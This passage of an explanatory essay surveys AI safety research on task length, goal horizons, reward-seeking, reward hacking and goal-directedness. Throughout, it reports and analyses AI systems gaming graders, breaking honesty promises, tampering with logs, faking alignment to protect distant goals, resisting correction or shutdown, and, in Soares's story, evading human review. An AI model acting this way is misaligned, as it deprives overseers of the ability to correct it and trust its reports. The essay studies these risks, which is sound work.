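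Statisticians disagree even about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. METR's alternative curves raise these horizons by up to 100% for recent models. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* instead concludes that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR fits a curve to tasks of typical difficulty and ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It also finds that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the data equally well. The rise from seconds to hours is far too large for any of these disputes to put it in doubt, but forecasts of when AI will manage month-long tasks depend heavily on how the disputes are resolved.

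### From test tasks to real work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that success half the time is a low standard, that the tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent improvement probably comes from tools and scaffolds around the models. The first two objections are sound, and METR accepts much of both. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and says no existing set of tasks is large or clean enough to measure a horizon at 99% success. The third objection matters less here because people will deploy the model and its tools together, and the combination has to be safe.

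OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

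Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit METR's benchmark. At 80% reliability, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. From the companies' own data, Naam calculates about nine minutes for agents at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These figures cover different models and use partly different units, because METR times people new to a project, while a company's researchers already know their own code. The gap is still too wide to dismiss. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and much real work has none of these.

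METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has begun to include much longer and more open-ended tasks in its tests, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

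Results on two other tests suggest that current weaknesses may not be permanent. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the aim, so it has to explore before it can plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize. Because the same model got both scores, the 30-point difference shows how much the setup can matter.

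The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It measures how often agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is still less than half, but a safety argument that relied on the 2.5% figure would have become much weaker in about a year.

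### What task length leaves out

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can work on a task for a long time. They are weaker evidence about how far ahead the systems plan, because an agent can finish a long task by making one short plan after another.

METR's typical example of a long task, debugging a complex system, is of this kind. Each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so the work requires memory and persistence. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. But nobody could plan the whole debugging job beforehand, because the later problems appear only after the earlier ones are fixed. The agent can plan one repair, run the tests and look again. The running totals are an even clearer case, since GPT-5 completed more than 2,000 steps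 with no planning.

Success on long tasks is still some evidence that an agent plans ahead, because many long projects include early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how a program will store its data. An agent that never looked beyond the next test would often make these decisions badly and have to rebuild much of its work. The evidence is weaker when it is easy to start again. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version in seconds, whereas a careless push in Sokoban is permanent. A more direct test would keep the task the same length but remove the feedback, for instance by making the agent commit to a full sequence of actions before it sees any results.

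People also still supply some of the planning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. The planning share is hard to interpret, because a one-page plan can guide a thousand pages of code. The interventions are better evidence, because people often had to redirect the work before it succeeded.

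Task length is even weaker evidence of an agent's goal horizon. An agent could do the equivalent of three days' work on a program with the sole aim of making the program's tests pass at the end.

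## How far ahead the goals reach when training episodes are short

An agent that works for three days solely to make a program's tests pass has nothing left to pursue once they pass. Rohin Shah is currently optimistic partly because he expects training will tend to produce goals like this one, which end when the work is scored.

In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers could easily end up accidentally training AI systems to deceive them, because inaccurate feedback will sometimes reward a convincing lie. But he did not expect developers to run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year. He guessed "a week or a month at most". His default prediction was therefore a system that cheats wherever cheating would raise its score at the end of the week. Such a system has little reason to take over the world, because that would mainly help with an ambitious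 goal that reaches much further ahead.

Shah granted that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones. He knew of no argument that ruled this out and considered it plausible enough to work on preventing, but he denied that anyone had shown it to be the likely result. His argument also relies on a forecast that companies will train their systems on short tasks, and they could choose longer ones.

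### What the score leaves out

An episode is one attempt at a training task, from the first step to the final score. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically try to maximise the expected total of future rewards and give later rewards less weight, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* explains. If r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on until the episode ends at step T, the total is

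r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

Suppose a coding agent could set up a hidden account on its company's servers. It would lose 1 point now, because its program would be late, and gain 100 points later. If the 100 points arrive within the episode, the act increases the total as long as 100 × 0.99ᵗ is greater than 1, which is true up to 458 steps ahead. If they arrive after the episode, only the loss of 1 point counts toward the total. Training then makes the act less likely, and would do so even if the later reward were a million points. Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting but still leaves out rewards after the episode, because the sum stops at T.

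The relevant time span is the length of the training episodes. Customers may let an agent run for weeks, but this rewards the agent for looking weeks ahead only if developers score the results and train on them. A short episode can still contain a large project. If an agent can do a month of human work in a day, it can do seven months of human work in a one-week episode.

### A distant goal that earns the same score

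The example shows that training discourages acts that sacrifice score for a later payoff, but training may not remove the desire for later payoffs, because an agent can have that desire without acting on it.

Suppose a company trains three coding agents with different goals. The loyal agent tries to write the program its developers want. The score-seeker tries to get a high score. The schemer wants to control the company's servers in ten years, and it expects the developers to change its goals if it scores badly. If the scoring is accurate, all three write the same good program and get the same score. The schemer could create a hidden account, but it holds off for now because doing so would lose it a point and draw attention. A clumsier schemer would create the account, and training would weaken whatever led it to do so. Training therefore acts against distant goals that lead to low-scoring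 behaviour during an episode, but not against those that lead to good behaviour throughout it.

This possibility does not make schemers likely. For that, something would have to produce the distant goal and then preserve or strengthen it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one way a trait can spread without earning any reward itself. The researchers trained a very simple policy on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions, and they varied how common an unrelated trait was among the good actions. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was less common, although the reward was the same in every case. When no action showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

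A distant goal might spread in the same way if attempts influenced by it happened to score better than others. If the goal had no connection with the score, this kind of selection would neither favour nor remove it. The toy experiment cannot show which case applies to a large language model, but it does show why a lack of reward for distant goals is not enough to prevent them.

There are also reasons to expect training to work against the schemer. It has to reason about its developers and its own future as well as the program, which takes up capacity it could use for the work. Gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever helps immediately, as it did with the partial rules for arithmetic, and a ten-year plan does not help with this week's program. The score-seeker needs less reasoning to produce the same behaviour, and the loyal agent may need even less. No one has measured how much these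 differences matter in a large model.

### Whether short-range AI would be enough

Shah's argument has a predecessor in Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accepted that someone might build an AI with long-term goals but doubted that it could defeat humanity. It would face people equipped with powerful AI systems that have only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge that meets a specification. To take over, AI systems with long-term goals would therefore have to be much more powerful than those with short-term goals in several key areas.

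Barak and Edelman gave two reasons to doubt this. One is that the world becomes less predictable further ahead. An elaborate weather model does much better than a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens. They expected the same of strategy, and so expected an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. As evidence, they cited scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. They argued that if long-range decisions rewarded raw cognitive ability most, the chief executives should have scored higher than the doctors.

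This evidence is weak, because an examination for young recruits measures only some of the abilities that a chief executive uses. The argument about prediction is stronger but incomplete. One reader objected that resources and technology accumulate, so an early advantage can grow instead of being erased by unpredictable events. Barak replied that the predictable part of such growth follows fairly simple rules, and great intelligence adds little to what those rules already predict. Another reader pointed out that AI systems with long-term goals might need only a slight advantage, perhaps equal to having 50% more computing power, for nearly everyone to adopt them. Such wide adoption could put them in charge of much of the economy, even though so small an advantage would not let them overpower humanity at once.

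Barak and Edelman's other reason is that they expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, because compounding errors make long tasks hard to learn as well as hard to complete. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task will seldom earn that reward, so it has little to learn from. They argued that a system trained on short-term objectives would consistently develop a long-term goal only if that goal were connected with the short-term objective.

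Barak and Edelman's example is an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, it might also write the tests for its own future work. It could then write a faulty test, accepting a low score on the present task to collect easy high scores later. Barak and Edelman considered this worry unfounded because training had rewarded the programmer for each task separately, never for the total. They drew a comparison with GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict the next token. GPT-3 did not write "blah" over and over, as it could have if its goal had been to predict well over its whole output. The first few repetitions would have been unlikely, but every later one would have been very easy to predict.

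The comparison shows that training on single steps need not produce a system that sacrifices one step for later ones. It is weaker evidence about systems that understand how developers train them, since GPT-3 had little ability to do so. It also depends on developers never training on anything that happens after the task.

A critic of the essay disputed that assumption. Suppose a company scores an AI programmer by how well its software seems to run. The AI can raise its score by writing good software, but also by altering the logs or deleting users' complaints. Months later, the company talks to some users directly, discovers the tampering, and adds these cases to the training data, labelled as bad behaviour. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper in ways that a check several months later won't detect. In the second case, the company has trained a system that takes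 into account outcomes months away, although it wanted help with a short task.

The same reader described this as selection within a mixed population. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, a company that removes every system it catches will be left with the 5%. The reader guessed a 40% chance of serious trouble from tampering that leads to this kind of conflict, and a 25% chance from systems that behave well in training to protect distant goals.

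Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the danger the reader was describing. He also thought that hidden long-term goals would refute the essay only if they arose extremely consistently, since otherwise people could rely on the systems that lacked them. The reader agreed that inconsistency would help, but doubted that people could tell which systems had such goals.

This exchange also shows a weakness in Shah's argument. He took the length of a training run as the limit on how far ahead a system's goals reach, but the relevant limit is the latest outcome that affects training. Developers who add incidents from last year to this year's training data have extended that limit, even if every episode lasts an hour. Whether the system's goals also reach further ahead depends on whether it learns the intended lesson.

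### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Shah predicts that a system trained on short episodes will seek reward. Barak and Edelman similarly treat a trained system as maximising its training objective. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that neither view follows from how reinforcement learning works. In his account, as in Shah's 2019 account of heuristics, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the system does not have to represent reward or have it as a goal.

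In an example from Redwood Research, an AI earns reward for picking up trash, and training strengthens a heuristic for grabbing nearby trash. That heuristic need not refer to reward. But training would also strengthen a pattern that favours actions with high predicted reward, because that leads to grabbing trash too.

Turner's point is often reassuring, because a system that does not care about reward will not seize control of how reward is assigned. But it also removes a reason to expect short-term goals. The end of the episode matters to a system that seeks reward because its score is final then. A system that has learned to care about clean floors has no such stopping point and might care about clean floors next year. It might equally have no preference about next year, and Redwood Research notes that a network can have motivations without a coherent long-term goal.

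It therefore matters whether real systems aim at reward. During training, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the system's output. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, the loyal agent and the score-seeker behave alike, so observing a system in training usually can't show which of the two it is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

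The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code. A model that follows its users should adopt the style it believes they prefer, while a score-seeker should adopt the style it believes the grader prefers.

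The documents had to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences. In earlier trials, the researchers had told models only what one party preferred, and the models inferred that other parties would agree. A model that wrote in the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please its users. The researchers also left out any description of how AI models behave, so that a model could not imitate it. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the correct party each time.

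They then applied it to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, its preferences changed comparatively little. The trend therefore seems specific to the grader, not just a result of later versions of the model absorbing documents better.

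In another test, where more was at stake than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

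The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only with such a grader would have seen an improvement. That test would not have shown how heavily the model's honesty depended on this belief.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model increasingly sensitive to what its grader rewards. It counts against Turner's claim if that claim means that trained systems do not care about reward, but not if it means only that they need not. Turner allowed that some trained agents might care strongly about reward, and denied only that this was inevitable.

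A later attempt to repeat the experiment supports the narrower claim. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. This was a small project for a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or on how developers train it.

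Models' internal representations provide other evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using that representation to earn reward at least some of the time.

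### Why varied training may matter

One possible reason for the difference between o3 and Olmo is the variety of their training tasks. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates among 100 games. A trick that works in only one game could help in about 100 of those updates, while working out what the grader rewards and doing it could help in all 10,000. This general strategy can therefore overtake the tricks even if it is rare at first.

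In the mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking becomes dominant. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

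If this is right, the trend is likely to continue, because developers train on many kinds of task to make their models broadly useful. But other general strategies work as well as seeking reward. Doing what the developers intend works wherever the grader is accurate, and so does complying during training for the sake of a distant goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that all score well in training, and stresses that such motives are far from certain to arise. Training on varied tasks helps to explain why a general strategy might replace many narrow heuristics, but it does not determine which general strategy a model will adopt or how far ahead its goals will reach.

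Højmark and colleagues' test cannot determine this either. They distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which wants approval in order to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The schemer is the second kind. Both kinds change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change, so both would produce the results for o3. The data therefore fit Shah's prediction well, but they also fit the schemer that worries his critics.

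### How harmful a short goal can be

Recent incidents mostly look like the work of score-seekers. Models have hacked a multibillion-dollar company, interfered with government data and reported a made-up homicide to the police. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that they did this to maximise their test scores rather than to dominate the world. Booth also describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models mathematics problems and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time.

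These cases support Shah's forecast of what short training episodes produce. They also show that a model can do real damage while pursuing a goal that ends with the test, so a short goal horizon doesn't limit how much harm a system can do within that horizon.

Short-term goals may not even rule out a bid for control. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize the process that gives it reward. Shah's argument assumes that taking over would require goals that reach much further ahead than a week. This is reasonable for today's systems, which would probably need months of preparation, but less so for a system that could take over within one episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways motives centred on scoring well might lead to humans losing power, though it calls its analysis speculative. The reader who criticised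 Barak and Edelman also suggested that many AI systems with separate short-term tasks could undermine human checks at the same time without sharing a long-term plan.

When nothing is scoring a score-seeker, its training gives it no reason to behave as its developers intend, so it might do nothing unusual or something no one has tested for.

### How far learned cheating spreads

Shah's argument would be much weaker if learning to cheat on short tasks regularly gave models broader, longer-lasting bad aims. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned reward hacking, which means scoring well by means its designers did not intend. *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which says that when the model learned to do this, "we see a sharp increase in all our misalignment evaluations". No one had trained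 it to misbehave in these other ways. When the researchers asked about its goals, the model sometimes reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic study that found a narrower effect. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the internet when encouraged to. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

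Hacker Opus resembles the system Shah predicts. It behaved badly on new tasks that had a grader, but mostly didn't when there was no grader. Similarly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This evidence is indirect, because the models may also have misunderstood what the tests were for.

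The two Anthropic results may differ because of how a model interprets its own cheating. Owain Evans and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general, but that the effect could disappear if the user had an innocent reason for wanting the code, such as a computer security class. A model that interprets cheating as the way to pass its training may likewise have no reason to infer that it is malicious. Højmark and colleagues report that developers can partly prevent cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour by using prompts that conflict less with what they reward, though the resulting models can still generalise in undesirable ways.

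Good behaviour can spread as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including some for deception and reward hacking. Training on health topics alone improved its behaviour in other areas.

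All these studies measure how widely a trait spreads across tasks, not how far ahead a goal reaches. A model that cheats on every kind of task may still have no goal that extends beyond the task it is doing. The reasoning about pretending to be aligned is more worrying in this respect, since a lasting pretence makes most sense for a system with something to gain later. Shah is sceptical of such examples. He told 80,000 Hours that in many of the cases he had examined, the model might be role-playing an evil AI from science fiction, and doing it poorly. No one has shown that a model trained only on short episodes has acquired a stable goal that lasts for years, but the studies so far were not designed to find one.

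### Keeping goals short on purpose

Barak and Edelman ended by recommending that researchers put more effort into building AI systems that are just as powerful but restricted to short horizons. People could use these systems to find security flaws and monitor other AI systems. They conceded that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but thought preventing this would be easier than giving a long-range AI exactly the right goals.

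This proposal differs from Shah's prediction. Shah expects short-term goals as a side effect of how companies are likely to train anyway, which makes them part of the default. A company that restricts the horizon on purpose has to design its training around the restriction, check that later outcomes do not influence training, and accept any loss of performance. That is alignment work, so its success would not show that AI is safe without such work.

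Developers can impose the restriction by having people judge in advance whether each of the system's actions looks sensible, and never rewarding the system for what happens afterwards. An AI programmer trained this way gains nothing by altering the logs, because they do not affect its score. But running a program is one of the best ways to test its quality, and this becomes more important as the AI surpasses the people who judge it. A company that gives up the test results may end up with a less useful system than its competitors.

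## Whether skill at long tasks brings stubborn pursuit of goals

Companies that want useful AI systems will keep training them to finish longer and harder jobs. Some researchers expect this skill to make the systems pursue goals stubbornly, even if their training episodes are short. A system that can overcome almost any obstacle may also overcome people's attempts to stop it.

Some people had noticed that language models do not seem to want anything very much, and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares, who works at the research institute Yudkowsky founded, replied that the models of the time were also poor at long projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

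He uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it achieves it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, a chess program wants checkmate if it wins however its opponent plays. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

The argument has four steps:

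1. Long, hard tasks throw up obstacles that no one foresaw.
2. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep finding ways round obstacles and returning to its target.
3. A person who tries to correct the system or switch it off can be one of those obstacles.
4. A sufficiently skilled system will therefore resist correction, unless something specific prevents it.

Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Like Shah, he points to evolution, noting that the gap between what it selected people for and what they want became obvious only when they invented birth control.

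Hardly anyone disputes that hard tasks bring surprises. It is almost a matter of logic that a person can be an obstacle, because a system usually can't finish its job once someone has switched it off. The other two steps are empirical. Whether success requires a stable target depends on how systems succeed, and whether skill brings resistance depends on what else they learn in training.

### What it takes to get round obstacles

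*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) gives the most detailed defense of the claim about stable targets. It considers tasks as large as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, where people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Developers can't give an AI a prepared response to every obstacle, because there are far too many and some will be of a kind that no one has met before. It takes much less computation for the AI to store the result it is after and work out a response when an obstacle appears. The best way to predict such a system is to ask which actions would lead to that result.

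A little experimental evidence supports this. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and describes simple tests for them. Models' scores on one test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. That fits the argument, but newer models do better on almost every test, so many unrelated skills would also correlate strongly. A model can also adapt well while it works and still stop as soon as someone asks it to.

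Readers of Soares's post raised a different doubt. One of his examples of a long task was writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. An author can decide what will happen, write it down, and use that note to stay on course while adding hints to the earlier chapters. Similarly, a scaffold can repeatedly prompt a language model for a way to reach a certain result despite the latest obstacle, while the model only answers each prompt. By Soares's definition, the model and scaffold together want the result, so his claim still holds. But the target is a line of text that people can read and change, and such a system need not resist correction.

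It is also unclear how hard a task has to be before the danger begins. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a real conversation with John Wentworth, traces the danger to the search for a plan. If someone listed every plan for curing cancer and ranked them by chance of working, most of the promising ones would involve acquiring resources in ways that harm people. On this view, even an AI that only writes plans for others to carry out would tend to propose dangerous ones.

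A commenter who had debated this with Yudkowsky replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and the commenter guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. Another commenter suggested that mathematics is safe because, unlike founding a company, it is isolated from the rest of the world. That is plausible, but it means that difficulty alone does not make a task dangerous. No one has worked out where the danger would start between a proof and a cancer cure.

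### What coherence theorems cannot show

An older argument uses mathematics to try to show that skill leads to goals. An AI that would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry could make all three trades, lose three pennies and end up with the fruit it started with. Coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices avoid certain inconsistencies, including this one, acts as if it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would single-mindedly pursue a goal.

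In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, which can be proved in two lines. A history is the complete record of what an AI has observed and done.

Given any policy, let U = 1 for histories in which every action is the one the policy would take, and U = 0 for all others.

The policy then always achieves U = 1, and no policy can do better.

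A robot whose motors follow a list of random numbers just twitches, but it perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. It will not gather resources or stop anyone from unplugging it. The theorems apply to this robot as well as to a ruthless strategist, so they alone are not enough to predict which kind of system developers will build.

There are sensible replies. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that a system is goal-directed if describing it as a maximiser is useful. The twitching robot's utility function only restates its behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what the robot will do next, but the short description "it is trying to give checkmate" predicts a chess program's moves in positions no one has seen. Yudkowsky replied that training which scores later outcomes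 will weed out strategies that go round in circles. Grace (2021) also argues that coherence pushes systems towards having goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests that systems may become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, although coherence excludes no behaviour.

Each of these replies adds something to the theorems, usually a claim about what training rewards. Shah did not object to adding such claims. He thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, but he wanted them to recognise that this was a forecast about developers, who could choose differently.

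Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote on this subject, points out that the theorems also do not mention time. Someone who refuses to lie today, even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies next week, is not minimising their total lies, but their preferences can still be consistent at each moment. This may put them at a disadvantage, but Carlsmith doubts that it is a large one, since charm and energy seem to contribute far more to people's success than immunity to cleverly designed bets.

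The obstacle argument does not depend on the theorems, so Shah's objection does not refute it. But the objection does mean that we can't hope to prove the argument without looking at how AI systems are trained.

### A goal for each task or one goal for all of them

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* (2024) accepts that AI systems will pursue goals flexibly and asks whether the goals will stay the same from one task to the next. Consider two claims about an AI:

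- In every task, there is some outcome that the AI pursues.
- There is some outcome that the AI pursues in every task.

An AI can pursue some outcome in every task without pursuing the same outcome in all of them. An assistant might set reminders and rearrange appointments to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, and in another conversation work on a scientific question. It gets around obstacles in both cases, and its goal of getting the person to the meeting outlasts the conversation, but it need not have a single goal across both tasks. The essay argues that Gillen and Barnett at best support the claim that the AI pursues some outcome in every task.

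Hidden scheming requires a goal that lasts across tasks, because a schemer behaves well in one task for the sake of something it will still want in later ones. A system whose goals come entirely from its instructions has no reason to do this. The essay finds no good explanation of why training would produce a lasting goal in addition to the temporary ones.

This objection is strong against the idea of a patient conspiracy but weaker against the claim about resisting correction. An AI told to make money for ten years has a reason to avoid being switched off during that time, even if it would have no interest in money under other instructions. One reader of the essay also imagined how a temporary goal could become permanent. A typing error turns one copy of an AI into a fanatic, and that copy hacks other computers and gives the same faulty instructions to more copies. This scenario requires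 an AI that is already very capable and has no other motive that would stop it.

The essay also distinguishes between having a reason to do something and having sufficient reason to do it. Most people could use more money, which is a reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but few people rob banks, because they care more about other things. Most arguments that AI systems will seek power show only that power would be useful to them. Predicting that they will seize it also requires showing that nothing else they care about outweighs its usefulness.

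### Rules that hold a planner back

People can pursue long-term goals while caring about other things. A sprinter may train for years to win a gold medal and never consider poisoning the other runners, even if no one would find out. A later reviewer of Soares's post argued that an AI system can likewise want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire can override the first when they conflict.

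Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, explains how this could happen in a system made of heuristics. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led to it. If so, training gradually builds many separate values, or shards, each active in certain contexts. A toddler who likes juice first learns to reach for juice that is in sight. As the child learns to plan, the same value makes plans that lead to juice more appealing. Other values, such as not upsetting a parent, can count against those plans. In this theory planning serves all the values, so getting better at it does not by itself create a goal that overrides them.

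Pope and Turner developed the theory mainly to explain people, and it remains largely untested in AI. The chess network that chose quiet moves over winning sacrifices at least shows that a learned habit can suppress a plan, but it leaves open whether such habits would still do so as planning improved.

Gillen and Barnett doubt that they would. They do not rule out constraints on an AI's behaviour, but they distinguish shallow constraints from deep ones. A rule against making false statements is shallow, because an AI can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, and a creative planner will tend to find such gaps. A rule against manipulating people is deeper, but to follow it, an AI has to consider whether its words left someone with less accurate beliefs. A rule about outcomes like this is much harder to specify and train.

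They also describe how an AI could appear to have learned a constraint without doing so. Suppose developers train an AI to solve puzzles and penalise it whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers. The AI might come to dislike hacking, or it might come to believe, falsely, that hacking does not work. Either would stop it from hacking in training, but an AI with the false belief could later discover its mistake and start hacking.

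Human experience fits both sides. Most people complete long projects without breaking important rules, but they live among others who are about as capable as they are and can catch and punish them. An AI much more capable than its overseers would not face that constraint. Some of the most skilful people, such as tax advisers, also spend their careers looking for gaps in the rules. Human experience shows that planning and restraint can coexist, but it is weak evidence about how restrained an AI would be if it were far better at planning than any person.

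Carlsmith writes that an AI forbidden to use one route to power might take the nearest route that its rules do not mention, or might give a rule too little weight and break it when enough is at stake. Making the rule absolute would not help much, because almost any action has a tiny chance of breaking it, so the AI would become too cautious to be useful. He concludes that developers will have to find a suitable weight, and that the rules would be easier to get right if the AI had fewer opportunities to seize power.

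### Deception without a habit of deceiving

Soares illustrates the problem with rules in an invented story about what he calls deep deceptiveness. An AI is designing an unusual bacterium and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive anyone, and it has learned to drop any line of thought that looks like the start of a deception.

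The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because people review the instructions, but the AI cannot think about avoiding review, because that thought would trigger its block. It does have a general habit of investigating unexplained delays. When it gets stuck on a problem, it also tends to restate the problem more abstractly, for example as a network of points and connections, and search for a path through it. It has used this method before for strategy games and for routing computer traffic. One part of the AI therefore describes the laboratory as a network, including which staff tend to check its work carefully, and another part searches the network for the quickest route. The route it finds is to wait for a particular day of the week and send a dozen small requests before the long one.

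The AI has found a way to avoid human review without having a thought it recognized as deceptive. Its block on deceptive thoughts had never been applied to networks, and extending it to them might have made the AI worse at strategy games. Each of its habits was harmless, and training had rewarded them for good reasons.

Soares's story directly challenges the hopeful version of the heuristic picture. Isnasene's original argument relied on training to punish anything that resembled misleading people, so that any heuristic for doing so would be rare and weak. But Soares's story involves no such heuristic for training to punish. Several honest habits can combine into a deception, just as the office robot's three rules combined into a plan that none of them contained, so checking the habits one at a time would not reveal the deception.

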